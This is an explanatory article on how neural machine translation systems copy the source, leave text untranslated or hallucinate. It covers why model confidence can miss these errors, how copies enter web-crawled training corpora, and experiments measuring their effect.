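# Copying, untranslated output and hallucination in neural machine translation, and why the model's own confidence can miss them

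## How a neural translator writes a sentence and scores its own confidence

In neural machine translation, a neural network takes in a sentence in one language and writes a sentence in another, one small unit of text at a time. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2025) traces the approach to 2013. Neural systems replaced statistical ones, which split the job among several components. Since 2017 the dominant design has been the transformer, which also underlies today's large language models, now used for translation too.

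Most of the output is fluent and much of it is good, but some of it fails in ways a human translator rarely would. The system may return the source sentence unchanged, drop half of it, or write a fluent sentence about something else. Newer systems still make such errors. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team analysed 5,000 real-world outputs of its previous translation model and found omissions or additions in 21.2% of them. The new model cut that share by 74%, to roughly one output in eighteen.

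A neural translator also assigns a probability to everything it writes. Whether that probability can reveal the failures depends on how the model computes it.

### Tokens, encoder and decoder

A neural translator reads and writes text as tokens. In early systems each token was a whole word, the vocabulary was limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words, and the system could not write any others. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) got around this limit with byte pair encoding, a method borrowed from data compression. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text into a new symbol, until the vocabulary is large enough. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words are split into several.

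Because a translator writes in pieces of words, it can spell out words that never occurred in its training data. Many developers build one vocabulary for both languages, which lets the translator write every piece it can read, so nothing in the mechanics keeps it from writing the source language. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018), for example, used one vocabulary of 40,000 token types for English and German.

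The classic design has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the whole source sentence and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its surroundings. The decoder then writes the translation from left to right. At each step, it computes a new set of weights, known as attention, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the encoder's vectors. It combines this sum with the tokens written so far to produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One special token means "end of sentence", and the decoder stops when it produces that token.

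Call the source sentence x and the translation y, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|y₁, x) × P(y₃|y₁, y₂, x) × …

Each factor is the probability of one token given the source and the tokens already written. So if the first three tokens are German, the fourth factor is the probability of a token that follows three German tokens, whatever language the user wanted. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, point out that the same formula describes end-to-end speech recognisers, with a recording in place of the source sentence.

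### Training on sentence pairs

The network learns these probabilities from sentence pairs, each a source sentence with its translation. Parliamentary proceedings and United Nations documents supply some of the pairs, and web crawls supply many more. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the target sentences summed over the training set D:

Loss = − Σ log P(y|x), over all pairs (x, y) in D

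By the product formula, the loss is the sum of one penalty per token. If the model gives a target token probability 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss; if it gives the token probability 0.01, the token adds 4.6. After each batch of examples, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to reduce these penalties. During training, the decoder continues from the correct previous tokens, even where it would have produced different ones.

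The loss counts whatever is on the target side as the right answer, regardless of its meaning or language. If the target is a copy of the source sentence, training makes copying more probable.

### Greedy decoding and beam search

A trained model can score any given translation, but finding a good one is a separate problem. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token outputs, far too many to score.

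Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never revises earlier choices. It is fast, but *Trainable Greedy Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) calls its results clearly sub-optimal. Suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.5 or "Today" with probability 0.4. The best continuation has probability 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "Today". Greedy decoding chooses "The", so its translation has a probability of at most 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, while the best translation starting with "Today" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

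At each step, beam search extends every partial output it holds by every possible token, scores the results, and keeps only the k best. A beam width of k = 2 is enough to find the better sentence in this example. According to Stap, production systems mostly use widths between 4 and 10.

Scoring by probability alone favors short outputs, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) notes that wider beams are better at finding those short outputs. The standard remedy is to divide the log-probability by some measure of length. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), a tuned version of this correction, together with a penalty for leaving source words uncovered, raised the BLEU score from 30.3 to 31.4.

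BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many of the output's one- to four-word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, with a deduction for output that is too short. It is good at identifying poor translations but weaker at telling good ones apart.

### What changes with a large language model

Most large language models have only a decoder, with no separate encoder, and their basic training task is to predict each token of ordinary text from the tokens before it. To get a translation, the user gives the model a prompt. A typical prompt in Stap's account gives the name of the source language and the sentence, then the name of the target language and a colon, and the model continues with the translation. Models learn this pattern from bilingual snippets in their training text, and developers usually train them further on real translations. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers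 1,600 languages, uses a one-line prompt that gives the sentence and names the source and target languages. The product formula still holds, with the whole prompt in place of x.

The main difference affecting these failures is that the source and translation now sit in one stream of text, where more German is an ordinary continuation of German. A general-purpose model can also refuse the request or write something irrelevant, which an older translation model is unlikely to do.

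The search method can also differ. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, describe an entry to this year's main translation competition that does not use beam search. A language model samples a series of candidate translations, each with a prompt to refine, and language models then compare the candidates in pairs and vote for a winner. The translator's probabilities affect which candidates are sampled but not which one is chosen.

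The best of these models translate much better than the older commercial services. In *Hy-MT3*, two language models judged translations on a scale of 0 to 100, and GPT-6.1-Sol averaged 92.1 across four sets of general tests, compared with 71.1 for Microsoft Translator.

### The failures

One German sentence can illustrate all of them: "Der Zug nach Bern fährt heute nicht, weil ein Baum auf den Gleisen liegt." A correct English translation is "The train to Bern is not running today because there is a tree on the tracks."

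| Failure | What goes wrong | Example output |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | The output repeats the source | Der Zug nach Bern fährt heute nicht, weil ein Baum auf den Gleisen liegt. |
| Partial copy | Part of the source comes through untranslated | The train to Bern is not running today, weil ein Baum auf den Gleisen liegt. |
| Wrong language | The output is in a language nobody asked for | Le train pour Berne ne circule pas aujourd'hui, car il y a un arbre sur les voies. |
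| Omission | Source content is missing | The train to Bern is not running today. |
| Detached hallucination | The output is fluent but unrelated to the source | The rooms were clean and the breakfast was excellent. |
| Repetition | The output is stuck in a loop | The train to Bern is the train to Bern, which is the train to Bern. |

These errors occur in practice. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) reports that translators based on language models produced Russian when asked for Chinese, returned English sentences unchanged, and repeated phrases. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) describes a German sentence about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm that was translated as a remark about a hotel near the train station.

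Copying is one kind of untranslated output, and a German paraphrase of the German source is another. Hallucination here means output detached from the source, either fluent but unrelated or stuck in repetition. Omission is a separate failure. Guerreiro and colleagues make the same distinction, while *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts every failure to follow the translation instruction as a kind of hallucination. *M^2PO* (2025) points out that omissions and fluent hallucinations are both hard to notice because the text reads fluently. A reader who knows no German would accept both the omission in the table and the hallucination about the hotel breakfast.

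Some copying is correct. Most names and numbers, including "Bern", are the same in German and English, and the German list "Japan, Peru, Portugal, Angola" is identical to its English translation. *Finding the Translation Switch* therefore counts an error only where translatable content stays in the source language.

A mechanical rule can get that distinction wrong. Ott and colleagues label a sentence pair a copy if at least half of the distinct words in the pair appear on both sides, ignoring punctuation and numbers. This rule counts the list of countries as a copy but misses the partial copy in the table, whose two sides share 8 of 21 distinct words (38%) even though half the sentence is still in German.

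### Confidence and the threshold check

A translator's confidence is the average log-probability per token of its own output. For an output of L tokens:

confidence = (1/L) × [log P(y₁|x) + log P(y₂|y₁, x) + … + log P(y_L|y₁, …, y_{L−1}, x)]

Zero would mean complete certainty at every step, and the further the number falls below zero, the less probable the output. Take "Das Haus ist klein" and the output "The house is small", with made-up probabilities, natural logarithms, and the end-of-sentence token left aside:

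| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| house | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| is | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| small | 0.70 | −0.357 |

The logs add up to −0.736. Dividing by the four tokens gives −0.184, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.83 per token. The probability of the whole sentence is only 0.48, and a twenty-token sentence with the same average log probability would come to about 0.025. Without the division by length, the check would mostly pick out long sentences.

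Averaging can hide a very improbable token if enough probable ones surround it. If "small" had probability 0.05 instead of 0.70, the average for the short sentence about the house would drop to −0.84, which stands out. But in a sentence with twenty other tokens at 0.95 each, one token at 0.05 gives an average of −0.19, almost the same as that of the original house sentence.

The average confidence also depends on how the system splits text into tokens. *Omnilingual MT* enlarged its vocabulary from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, which shortened the average sentence from 80.7 tokens to 44.8. A confidence of −0.2 therefore may not mean the same thing in two systems.

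The usual check accepts translations that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The score may come from a separate quality-estimation model, a network that rates translations without a reference translation, or it may be the translator's own confidence, which the system computes anyway. Guerreiro and colleagues set their cut-off so that each method they compared flagged about 5,000 of 1.3 million translations, the lowest-scoring 0.4%.

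A good threshold is hard to choose in advance. If it is too strict, reviewers have to check too many good translations, but loosening it lets more bad ones through. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Smart, not Hard*, avoided the problem by fixing a budget. They ranked a whole batch by score and sent the lowest-scoring share to a larger model instead of a human. Ranking by the small translator's own confidence worked about as well as choosing at random. But their goal was to find sentences that the larger model would translate better, and both models can fail on a hard sentence, so the result is only weak evidence about copies or hallucinations.

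A model's confidence also depends on what its training rewarded. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) describe probability as only weakly aligned with translation quality. They then trained language models to give better translations higher probability, using about 2,000 source sentences per language direction. Afterwards, the average log-probability tracked human judgements about as well as some dedicated quality-estimation models did, and sometimes better.

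To compare checks without choosing a threshold, researchers use ROC-AUC, the chance that a check rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect check scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. A score below 50% means the check tends to rate bad cases as safer than good ones.

Using a model's confidence to catch bad output assumes that bad output is always improbable. This assumption can fail because cross-entropy training rewards resemblance to the training data, and a copy of the source can receive a higher probability than a correct translation. That is how a confidence measure can score below 50%, which should be impossible if the assumption holds.

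## Audits of training data: how common identical pairs are

Every identical pair in the training data is a small lesson in copying, and most such pairs come from the web.

### How copies get into the data

To build a parallel corpus from the web, a crawler looks for pages that seem to exist in two languages, and software then matches their sentences. Often the only evidence that two pages belong together is their addresses. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), an audit of web-crawled corpora, explains that CCAligned, which covers 137 languages, pairs pages whose addresses differ only in a language code. A page with "/de/" in its address and the matching page with "/en/" become a candidate pair even if the site's owner never translated the second one. *Parallel Corpus Filtering via Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) describes the same problem on Chinese and Japanese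 sites, where the addresses can clearly indicate a translation although the text is a copy.

*On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) lists common kinds of text left untranslated on websites: menus, copyright notices in page footers, and original text on sites that are only partly translated.

Wrong language labels can produce datasets made up entirely of copies. JW300, a corpus from the website of Jehovah's Witnesses, has 417 language codes, and Kreutzer and colleagues found that 48 are for sign languages. The text under those codes is in a widely spoken language, mostly English or Spanish, probably because the pages contained videos with sign-language interpretation. The data for English and Zambian Sign Language consists of English sentences paired with themselves.

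Corpora made by hand also contain identical pairs. *CorIL* (2025), which presents a corpus of Indian languages, uses an automatic check to find these pairs, treats them as a sign that nobody translated the sentence, and corrects or removes them.

### What the audits counted

Ott and colleagues found that between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs in the WMT'14 English–German and English–French sets were copies. These sets, from the 2014 edition of the main translation competition, hold 4.5 million and 35.5 million pairs, so even the lower rate means about 50,000 copies in the German set and 390,000 in the French one. The hand-curated test sets contain none.

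The count depends on their 50% overlap rule (shared distinct words over all distinct words, or intersection over union). Take the menu of an online shop:

- English: Home | Products | News | Blog | Shop | Contact | Login
- German: Home | Produkte | News | Blog | Shop | Kontakt | Login

Each side has seven distinct words, five of which appear on both sides. The pair has 7 + 7 − 5 = 9 distinct words, so the overlap is 5/9, or 56%, and the rule labels the pair a copy. But the German menu is correct, because German websites use "Home", "Blog" and "Login".

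The 50% rule is also more lenient than it sounds. If both sides have n distinct words and share s of them, the overlap is s/(2n − s), which is one half only when s is two thirds of n. A target sentence with 60% of its words still in the source language has an overlap of 43%, so the rule does not flag it. The figure of 1.1% to 2.0% can therefore include correct translations, and it leaves out many half-translated sentences.

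Raw web data is worse. Khayrallah and Koehn read 200 German–English pairs from the raw version of ParaCrawl, a large web corpus, and judged only 23% acceptable. In 41%, the two sentences were not translations of each other. Another 4% were identical, 10% had English on both sides and 10% had German on both sides. So about a quarter of the pairs were in a single language, and only a sixth of those were exact copies. The 4% figure is based on eight pairs, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 2% to 8%. Khayrallah and Koehn warn that such figures depend heavily on how the crawl works.

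Both counts date from 2018 and cover only large European languages. Kreutzer and colleagues covered many more languages, with 51 volunteers labelling up to 100 random lines per language from corpora that included CCAligned, WikiMatrix (drawn from Wikipedia) and a later, filtered release of ParaCrawl. They put copies in a "wrong language" class instead of counting them separately, so the size of that class is a rough ceiling on the rate of bad copies. It was 9.4% in CCAligned, 6.1% in WikiMatrix and 3.4% in ParaCrawl with every language weighted equally. The figures fall to 3.6%, 1.4% and 1.0% when languages are weighted by their amount of text, because the smaller languages tend to have dirtier data.

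In *Quality Does Matter*, a later audit of web corpora for Sinhala and Tamil, two languages of Sri Lanka, Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2024) put copies in a separate class. They ranked the pairs in each corpus by LASER-3, an automatic score of how close two sentences are in meaning. They drew 250 pairs from the whole corpus and 250 from the 25,000 best-scoring pairs, and three translators judged each pair. A pair counted as a copy if most of the text on one side also appeared on the other.

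| Corpus | English–Sinhala, random | English–Sinhala, best-scoring | English–Tamil, random | English–Tamil, best-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 5.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| WikiMatrix | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 15.9% |
| CCMatrix | 1.6% | 7.1% | 2.9% | 51.5% |
| NLLB | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Rates in the random samples range from zero to about 6%, and most are close to what Ott and colleagues found in much older data. The translators agreed with one another only moderately (a correlation of 0.40 for Sinhala and 0.55 for Tamil), so a difference of one or two percentage points means little, but the 51.5% is far too large to be explained by their disagreement.

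Developers still train on these corpora. *DIETA* (2026), an Italian–English translation model, was trained on every public corpus for that language pair in the OPUS collection, including NLLB, which itself contains CCMatrix. The number of copies that reach a current model therefore depends largely on how developers clean the data.

### Matching words

The simplest cleaning step deletes every pair whose two sides are exactly the same. It takes very little computation, but it misses copies that differ by even one character. In the ParaCrawl sample, it would have removed the 4% with identical sides and left the 20% that had different text in the same language on both sides. It also deletes good pairs, such as the lists of country names that Khayrallah and Koehn mention. Removing duplicates, by contrast, deletes only repeated pairs, so one instance of each pair with identical sides remains.

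An overlap threshold also catches near-copies. Lowering it removes more half-translated sentences, but also more menus, addresses and product lists that are correct in both languages. Khayrallah and Koehn note that text can be nearly identical to many different degrees and that its usefulness is unclear, so no setting is obviously right. The threshold also doesn't help when two unrelated German sentences are paired, because they may share hardly any words.

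### Language identification

For those, the cleaner needs a language classifier, which guesses the language of each side, typically from short sequences of letters. The filter keeps a pair only if both guesses match the expected languages. An exact copy can never pass, because both sides get the same label and the filter expects two different ones.

*Dual Conditional Cross-Entropy Filtering of Noisy Parallel Corpora* (2018) applied this filter to raw German–English web data and removed nearly 70% of the pairs. A translation model trained on the rest showed no copying on the development sets. In Khayrallah and Koehn's sample, only 27% of pairs were identical or had a wrong language on at least one side. The two samples may not be comparable, but the gap suggests that the filter removes far more than wrong-language text. Some of the extra pairs removed are lines full of numbers and punctuation,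 to which the classifier assigns a more or less random language. Khayrallah and Koehn counted one such line, a comment header with a date, a time and a count, as a good pair.

*Detecting Various Types of Noise for Neural Machine Translation* (Herold, Rosendahl and colleagues, 2022) mixed clean pairs with an equal number of artificial copies and measured how often a filter sorted a pair correctly. Language identification scored 97% for German–English and 86% for Khmer–English. No exact copy can pass this filter, so all the errors must be clean pairs that it discarded. Since clean pairs made up half of each mixture, the filter discarded about 6% of the clean German–English pairs and 28% of the clean Khmer–English ones. Some of the discarded Khmer–English pairs may have been poor, since Herold and colleagues had doubts about the quality of that "clean" corpus.

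Filtering the dirtiest data loses even more good material. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a stronger classifier and ran it on the parts of CCAligned where less than half the pairs were correct. The median share of good material rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall, the proportion of good material that survives, fell by 77.5%. The Lingala data shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000, probably too few to train anything useful.

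Short segments give the language classifier little evidence, and a half-translated sentence gets a single label, which may well be the expected one. Related languages are even harder to tell apart, because classifiers often mistake a small language for its larger relative. WikiMatrix lists Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian separately, but also has a Serbo-Croatian category that covers all three. A correct translation between Croatian and Bosnian can be identical to the source sentence, and all three filters would remove it.

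### Scoring pairs with translation models

A model can also judge whether the two sides fit each other. The method known as dual conditional cross-entropy uses two translators trained on clean data, one for each direction. Each reads one side of the pair and computes how improbable the other side is, per word. *Low-Resource Corpus Filtering using Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (2019) describes the score as the average of the two results plus a penalty for disagreement:

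score = ½(H_F + H_B) + |H_F − H_B|

H_F is the forward cross-entropy and H_B the backward one, and lower scores are better. With made-up numbers, a pair at 2.0 and 2.4 scores 2.2 + 0.4 = 2.6, while a pair at 1.0 and 5.0 scores 3.0 + 4.0 = 7.0. The penalty for the difference helps catch omissions. If the target leaves out half the source, the forward model may predict the short target easily, but the backward model cannot predict the half of the source that is missing.

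Herold and colleagues tested a variant that drops the penalty and adds two language models to check that each side is in the expected language. On German–English, it sorted 93% of the mixture correctly when the copies were in one language, but only 62% when they were in the other. Guessing would give 50%. Their description doesn't make clear which result belongs to which language.

The scoring models also need clean training data. A translation model that had already learned to copy would give identical pairs a high probability, so the filter would keep them. Cleaning pipelines therefore usually apply other filters first. *Announcing CzEng 2.0 Parallel Corpus with over 2 Gigawords* (2020) describes a pipeline for a Czech–English corpus that removes extremely long sentences, then applies language identification, then uses dual cross-entropy. Its cut-offs are lenient, and the release includes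 the scores so that users can filter more strictly.

### Why sentence embeddings favor copies

LASER, the family of models behind the ranking in the Sri Lankan audit, turns a sentence into a vector called an embedding. The encoder gets no information about the input language, and its training pushes sentences with the same meaning towards the same vector. This makes it good at finding translations, but it also means that two identical sentences get exactly the same vector, so no translation can be closer to the source than an untranslated copy.

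The usual score divides the similarity of the two sentences by their average similarity to their nearest neighbours in the other language. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) recounts that developers introduced the division because the same raw similarity, say 0.8, can mean different things for different sentences and language pairs. The division does not correct for copies, which can still score higher than good translations. Suppose each sentence's four nearest neighbours are its partner in the pair and three sentences with a similarity of 0.6. A good translation with a similarity of 0.85 scores 0.85/0.66 = 1.28, while a copy, with a similarity of 1, scores 1/0.70 = 1.43.

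Herold and colleagues measured the effect with their mixtures of clean pairs and copies. The LASER score sorted only 14% to 15% of the German–English mixture correctly, and 2% to 4% of the Khmer–English one. The better-scoring half of the German–English mixture therefore contained about 85% of the copies. This is much worse than guessing, and the ranking is inverted in the same way as that of a confidence measure with a ROC-AUC below 50%.

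Ranking a web corpus can concentrate copies among the top pairs. In the English–Tamil part of CCMatrix, copies made up 2.9% of a random sample but 51.5% of the sample from the top 25,000 pairs. Ranathunga and colleagues recommend ranking a web corpus and training on the best part, where their translators found fewer errors overall. But on this corpus, following that advice without another filter would raise the share of copies almost eighteenfold. The effect varies by corpus. NLLB contains few copies, and in the English–Sinhala part of CCAligned, the top-ranked sample had fewer copies than the random sample.

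Multiplying the embedding score by the result of language identification (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) brought accuracy on copies back to 97% for German–English and 86% for Khmer–English. Exact copies are therefore easy to filter out, though the filter also removes some good pairs.

Newer cleaning methods use larger models, which have their own gaps. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* reports that quality-estimation models tend to give higher scores to languages that their documentation lists as covered, and that coverage of the target language matters more than coverage of the source. A cut-off that works for German may therefore discard good pairs in a language the model covers poorly. *DIETA* used a language model, Phi-4, to filter English–Italian pairs by asking it a yes-or-no question: whether the two sentences were translations of each other.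 About 208 million pairs remained after this filtering. To reject a pair in which both sides are the same English sentence, the model must take into account that neither side is Italian, because their meanings match.

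## Experiments that add identical pairs to the training data

In 2018, two groups measured how much harm copies do, which counting them in a corpus does not show. They added identical pairs to clean training data in known amounts and trained translation models on the result.

### What a small share of copies does

Khayrallah and Koehn studied German-to-English translation. Their clean corpus had about 83 million tokens in each language, drawn from parliamentary proceedings, news commentary and EU press releases. They took German sentences from this corpus, paired each one with itself, and added these pairs in amounts from 5% to 100% of the clean data. On every mixture they trained a neural system and an older phrase-based statistical system, and they tested both on 3,004 news sentences. The neural system was an encoder-decoder with attention, built from recurrent networks, which transformers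 have since replaced.

| Copies added, relative to the clean data | Copies as a share of all pairs | Neural system, BLEU | Phrase-based system, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 5.6 | 23.8 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 3.2 | 23.4 |
| 100% | 50% | 3.2 | 21.1 |

The neural system lost more than a third of its score at the smallest dose and was useless at 20%. The phrase-based system barely changed until half of its training pairs were copies, even though Khayrallah and Koehn also trained its language model on the German text. (They give the neural system's first loss as 9.6 BLEU in their text and 9.8 in their table. The scores differ by 9.6, and rounding can't stretch that to 9.8, so the table probably contains a slip.)

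The neural scores collapsed because the system often copied the source instead of translating it. When copies equal to 20% of the clean data were added, they made up a sixth of the training pairs, but 60% of the system's outputs were exact copies of the German source. With 10%, 57% of the outputs were fewer edits away from the source than from the reference translation, so many of them must have been at least partial copies. The phrase-based system never produced more than one exact copy.

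During training, the BLEU score of the noisy systems on held-out text first rose and then fell, which Khayrallah and Koehn attributed to overfitting on the copies. A developer who watched only the training loss could miss this decline, because the loss measures how well the model predicts each token after a correct prefix. A model can predict the next word well when given four correct English words, but start in German and stay in German when it has to generate the whole sentence itself.

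The experiment was a harsh test, though, because the copies came from the clean corpus itself, and nothing about a German sentence indicated whether English or German should follow. When Khayrallah and Koehn instead added as many German–French pairs as there were clean pairs, only 6.7% of the outputs were in French. They explain that the French data came from a different kind of text than the news test set, so the test sentences resembled the clean pairs more. Real copies are often menus and page footers, and a model might learn from them to copy mainly menus and footers.

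Another result suggests that real copies do serious damage anyway. Adding as much raw ParaCrawl data as clean data lowered the neural system's score from 27.2 to 17.3 BLEU, while the phrase-based system gained 1.2. About 4% of the ParaCrawl pairs were identical, and the loss was almost the same as when artificial copies were added at 5%. Mismatched pairs were far more common in the ParaCrawl data, but adding artificial mismatches equal to half the clean corpus lowered the score by only 1.1 BLEU. The most likely causes are therefore the copies and the pairs that had different German text on both sides. However, nobody trained a system on the same crawl with only the copies removed, so this is an inference from a small sample.

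### How a wider beam finds more copies

Ott and colleagues came across copying while studying the known tendency of translation models to get worse when beam search keeps more candidates, even though the wider search finds outputs with higher probability. On 500 English–French test sentences, increasing the beam width from 5 to 200 lowered the BLEU score from 41.6 to 33.5.

They found the cause by sampling translations of four test sentences from the model and plotting each one's log-probability against its BLEU score. Translations with a high BLEU score all had a high log-probability, but one cluster had an extremely high log-probability and an extremely low BLEU score. The source was an English sentence about when and where nine episodes of a series would be available, and the model had copied it almost word for word instead of translating it.

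To test the idea, the researchers took 270,000 English–German pairs of news commentary that contained no copies and, with a fixed probability, replaced the German target with a copy of the English source. They trained convolutional networks, another design that predates the transformer's dominance, on the altered data. Replacing 1% of the targets lowered the score by 3.3 BLEU at a beam width of 20. Replacing 10% lowered it by more than half at every beam width except 1 (greedy decoding).

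The effect on real data is much milder. For a model trained on the English–French competition data, where copies made up at most about 2% of the pairs, the share of copies in the output rose slowly with the beam width:

| Beam width | Copies in the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 3.5% |

At the beam widths that production systems use, the damage to the average score is small, since an extra 0.9% of untranslated sentences would lower a BLEU score of 41 by about 0.4. The translation still fails completely for a reader who gets one of those sentences.

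To see why beam width matters, Ott and colleagues computed the average token probability at each position for three texts: the reference translation, the beam search output, and a copy of the source. The first token of the copy had a very low probability, about equal to the rate of copies in the training data, as it should in a well-fitted model. After three copied tokens, though, each further one was almost certain. In the training data, a target sentence that starts with three words of the English source nearly always repeats the rest.

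Suppose the first token of the copy has a probability of 0.02. Greedy decoding will drop it if any French word is more probable. A beam of 20 will keep it if it is among the twenty most probable first tokens. From the fourth token on, the copy loses almost no probability, while every translation keeps losing probability to alternative wordings, so the copy only has to stay in the beam for the first few steps to overtake them.

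Single words show a similar dependence on context. In *Context and Copying in Neural Machine Translation*, Knowles and Koehn (2018) put words into sentence templates to see whether an English–German system translated them. The training data left the word "June" in English only 0.8% of the time, but after "Therefore, Mrs" the system copied it, writing "Frau June". The more often a context went with copying in training, the more often the system copied even words it had learned to translate. It also copied unfamiliar proper nouns more often in capitals (94.4% of the time) than in lower case (40.2%).

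### What random samples contain

Sampling from a model at random, instead of using beam search, shows how often it has learned to copy. Ott and colleagues sampled from their noisy English–German models and found too few exact copies of the source when copies were rare among the training targets, and too many when they were common.

Once they also counted partial copies, using their 50% overlap rule, the total matched the share of copies in the training data. The training data contained no partial copies, so the model had spread some of the probability that belonged to exact copies over similar sentences. Ott and colleagues suspect the cause is the smoothness of neural networks, which makes it hard to give one sentence a high probability and very similar sentences none.

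Given this result, much of the excess copying comes from the search rather than the model. A model that copies 1% of the time when sampled has learned its data correctly, but beam search raises that rate well above 1%. The result also means that a check for exact copies will miss some of the output that copy noise causes.

### Filtering the data and discarding copies

Ott and colleagues tried two remedies on the 2017 English–German competition data. The first was to clean the training set by scoring all 5.9 million pairs with a model trained on the news commentary and keeping about 4 million. The second was to change the search, without changing the model, so that it discarded any finished output that overlapped the source by 50% or more.

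Each method removed most of the decline at large beam widths, and using both gave the best result, 0.5 BLEU above the original system. The filter dropped almost a third of the data, so part of this modest gain may come from removing other kinds of bad pairs.

Discarding copies at the end of the search takes very little computation and needs no retraining. However, it has the same faults as the overlap rule, and it works only if the beam still contains a translation when the copy is discarded.

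### Which language the copy is in

Target-language text on the source side, the reverse of the case discussed so far, is nearly harmless. Khayrallah and Koehn added English sentences paired with themselves to the training data of the same German–English system, and this never lowered its score by more than 0.5 BLEU. With as many copies as clean pairs, the system scored 26.9, compared with 3.2 when the copies were in German.

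The training pairs themselves suggest why. With German copies, the data contains both of these:

- Das Haus ist klein → The house is small
- Das Haus ist klein → Das Haus ist klein

When a German sentence is paired with both its English translation and a copy of itself, the model must divide its probability between two incompatible outputs. English copies, such as "The house is small → The house is small", avoid this conflict because the input language determines whether the model should translate or copy. Users of a German–English system enter German, so they rarely trigger the copying of English. Every target sentence is also in English, so the decoder isn't trained to produce German.

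A filter that deletes identical pairs without checking their language therefore removes harmless pairs, some of them useful, along with the damaging ones. In *Copied Monolingual Data Improves Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Currey, Miceli Barone and Heafield added identical pairs in the target language on purpose. For Turkish and English, they had only 207,000 real sentence pairs, so they added about 415,000 target-language sentences twice, once with a machine translation as the source and once with a copy. Copies made up 40% of the mixture, eight times the share that lowered the score of Khayrallah and Koehn's system by a third.

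Adding the copies to otherwise identical training raised BLEU by up to 1.2 for Turkish and for Romanian. BLEU stayed the same for German, which had almost 6 million real pairs. Most of the benefit seems to come from names. Of the words that should pass through unchanged, the English–Romanian system copied 78.5%, up from 71.5% without the copies. Without them, the Turkish–English system turned the football coach Phillip Cocu into "Phillip Coker" and the company Metcash into "Metah". The output did not become more fluent, although Currey and colleagues had expected it to.

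*Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation* (Burlot and Yvon, 2019) reports smaller gains when adapting a translator to parliamentary text. Copies of target-language sentences raised BLEU on one of the parliamentary test sets from 31.25 to 31.65 for English–French and from 21.36 to 22.15 for English–German. On news text, the English–French score fell from 33.06 to 32.80. The results on parliamentary text improved further when Burlot and Yvon marked every copied source word with a language tag, so that the model could not confuse the French "resume" with the English word.

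They also measured how well the model had learned to copy. The average cross-entropy was 0.33 on a test set with the same French sentences on both sides, compared with 58.52 with real English sources. These must be totals for whole sentences, since guessing uniformly among 36,000 tokens would give only about 10.5 per token. If they are in natural logarithms, 0.33 corresponds to a probability of about 0.72 for the entire copied sentence. Few correct translations of any length get a probability that high. The copying did no harm here only because English input did not trigger it.

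*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) found that Transformers also do worse with noise on the target side than on the source side. It corrupted characters, deleted words and shuffled sentences on one side at a time. It did not test copies, but the asymmetry makes sense for any kind of noise, because training penalises the model only for its predictions of target tokens.

### Copying inherited from pre-training

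A translation model can learn to copy before it is trained on any sentence pairs. Many developers start from a model pre-trained on plain text in many languages. One such model, mBART, learns to restore sentences with missing words. Most of the words are still there, so about 65% of the text it must produce is copied from the input. In translation, the figure is below 10%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*, compared a transformer trained from scratch with one that started from mBART. Both learned English–German translation from the same 4.5 million sentence pairs. After 100 training steps, 89% of the words in the pre-trained model's output were copied from the source, while the other model had copied nothing. With more training, the pre-trained model copied less and the other copied more, but the pre-trained model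 still copied slightly more at the end.

| | Reference translations | Trained from scratch | Pre-trained | Pre-trained, with copying penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied words, as a share of all words | 8.5% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Wrong copies, as a share of copied words | – | 17.4% | 27.6% | 16.8% |
| Sentences that overlap the source by more than half, out of 3,003 | 9 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| BLEU | – | 28.3 | 29.4 | 29.6 |

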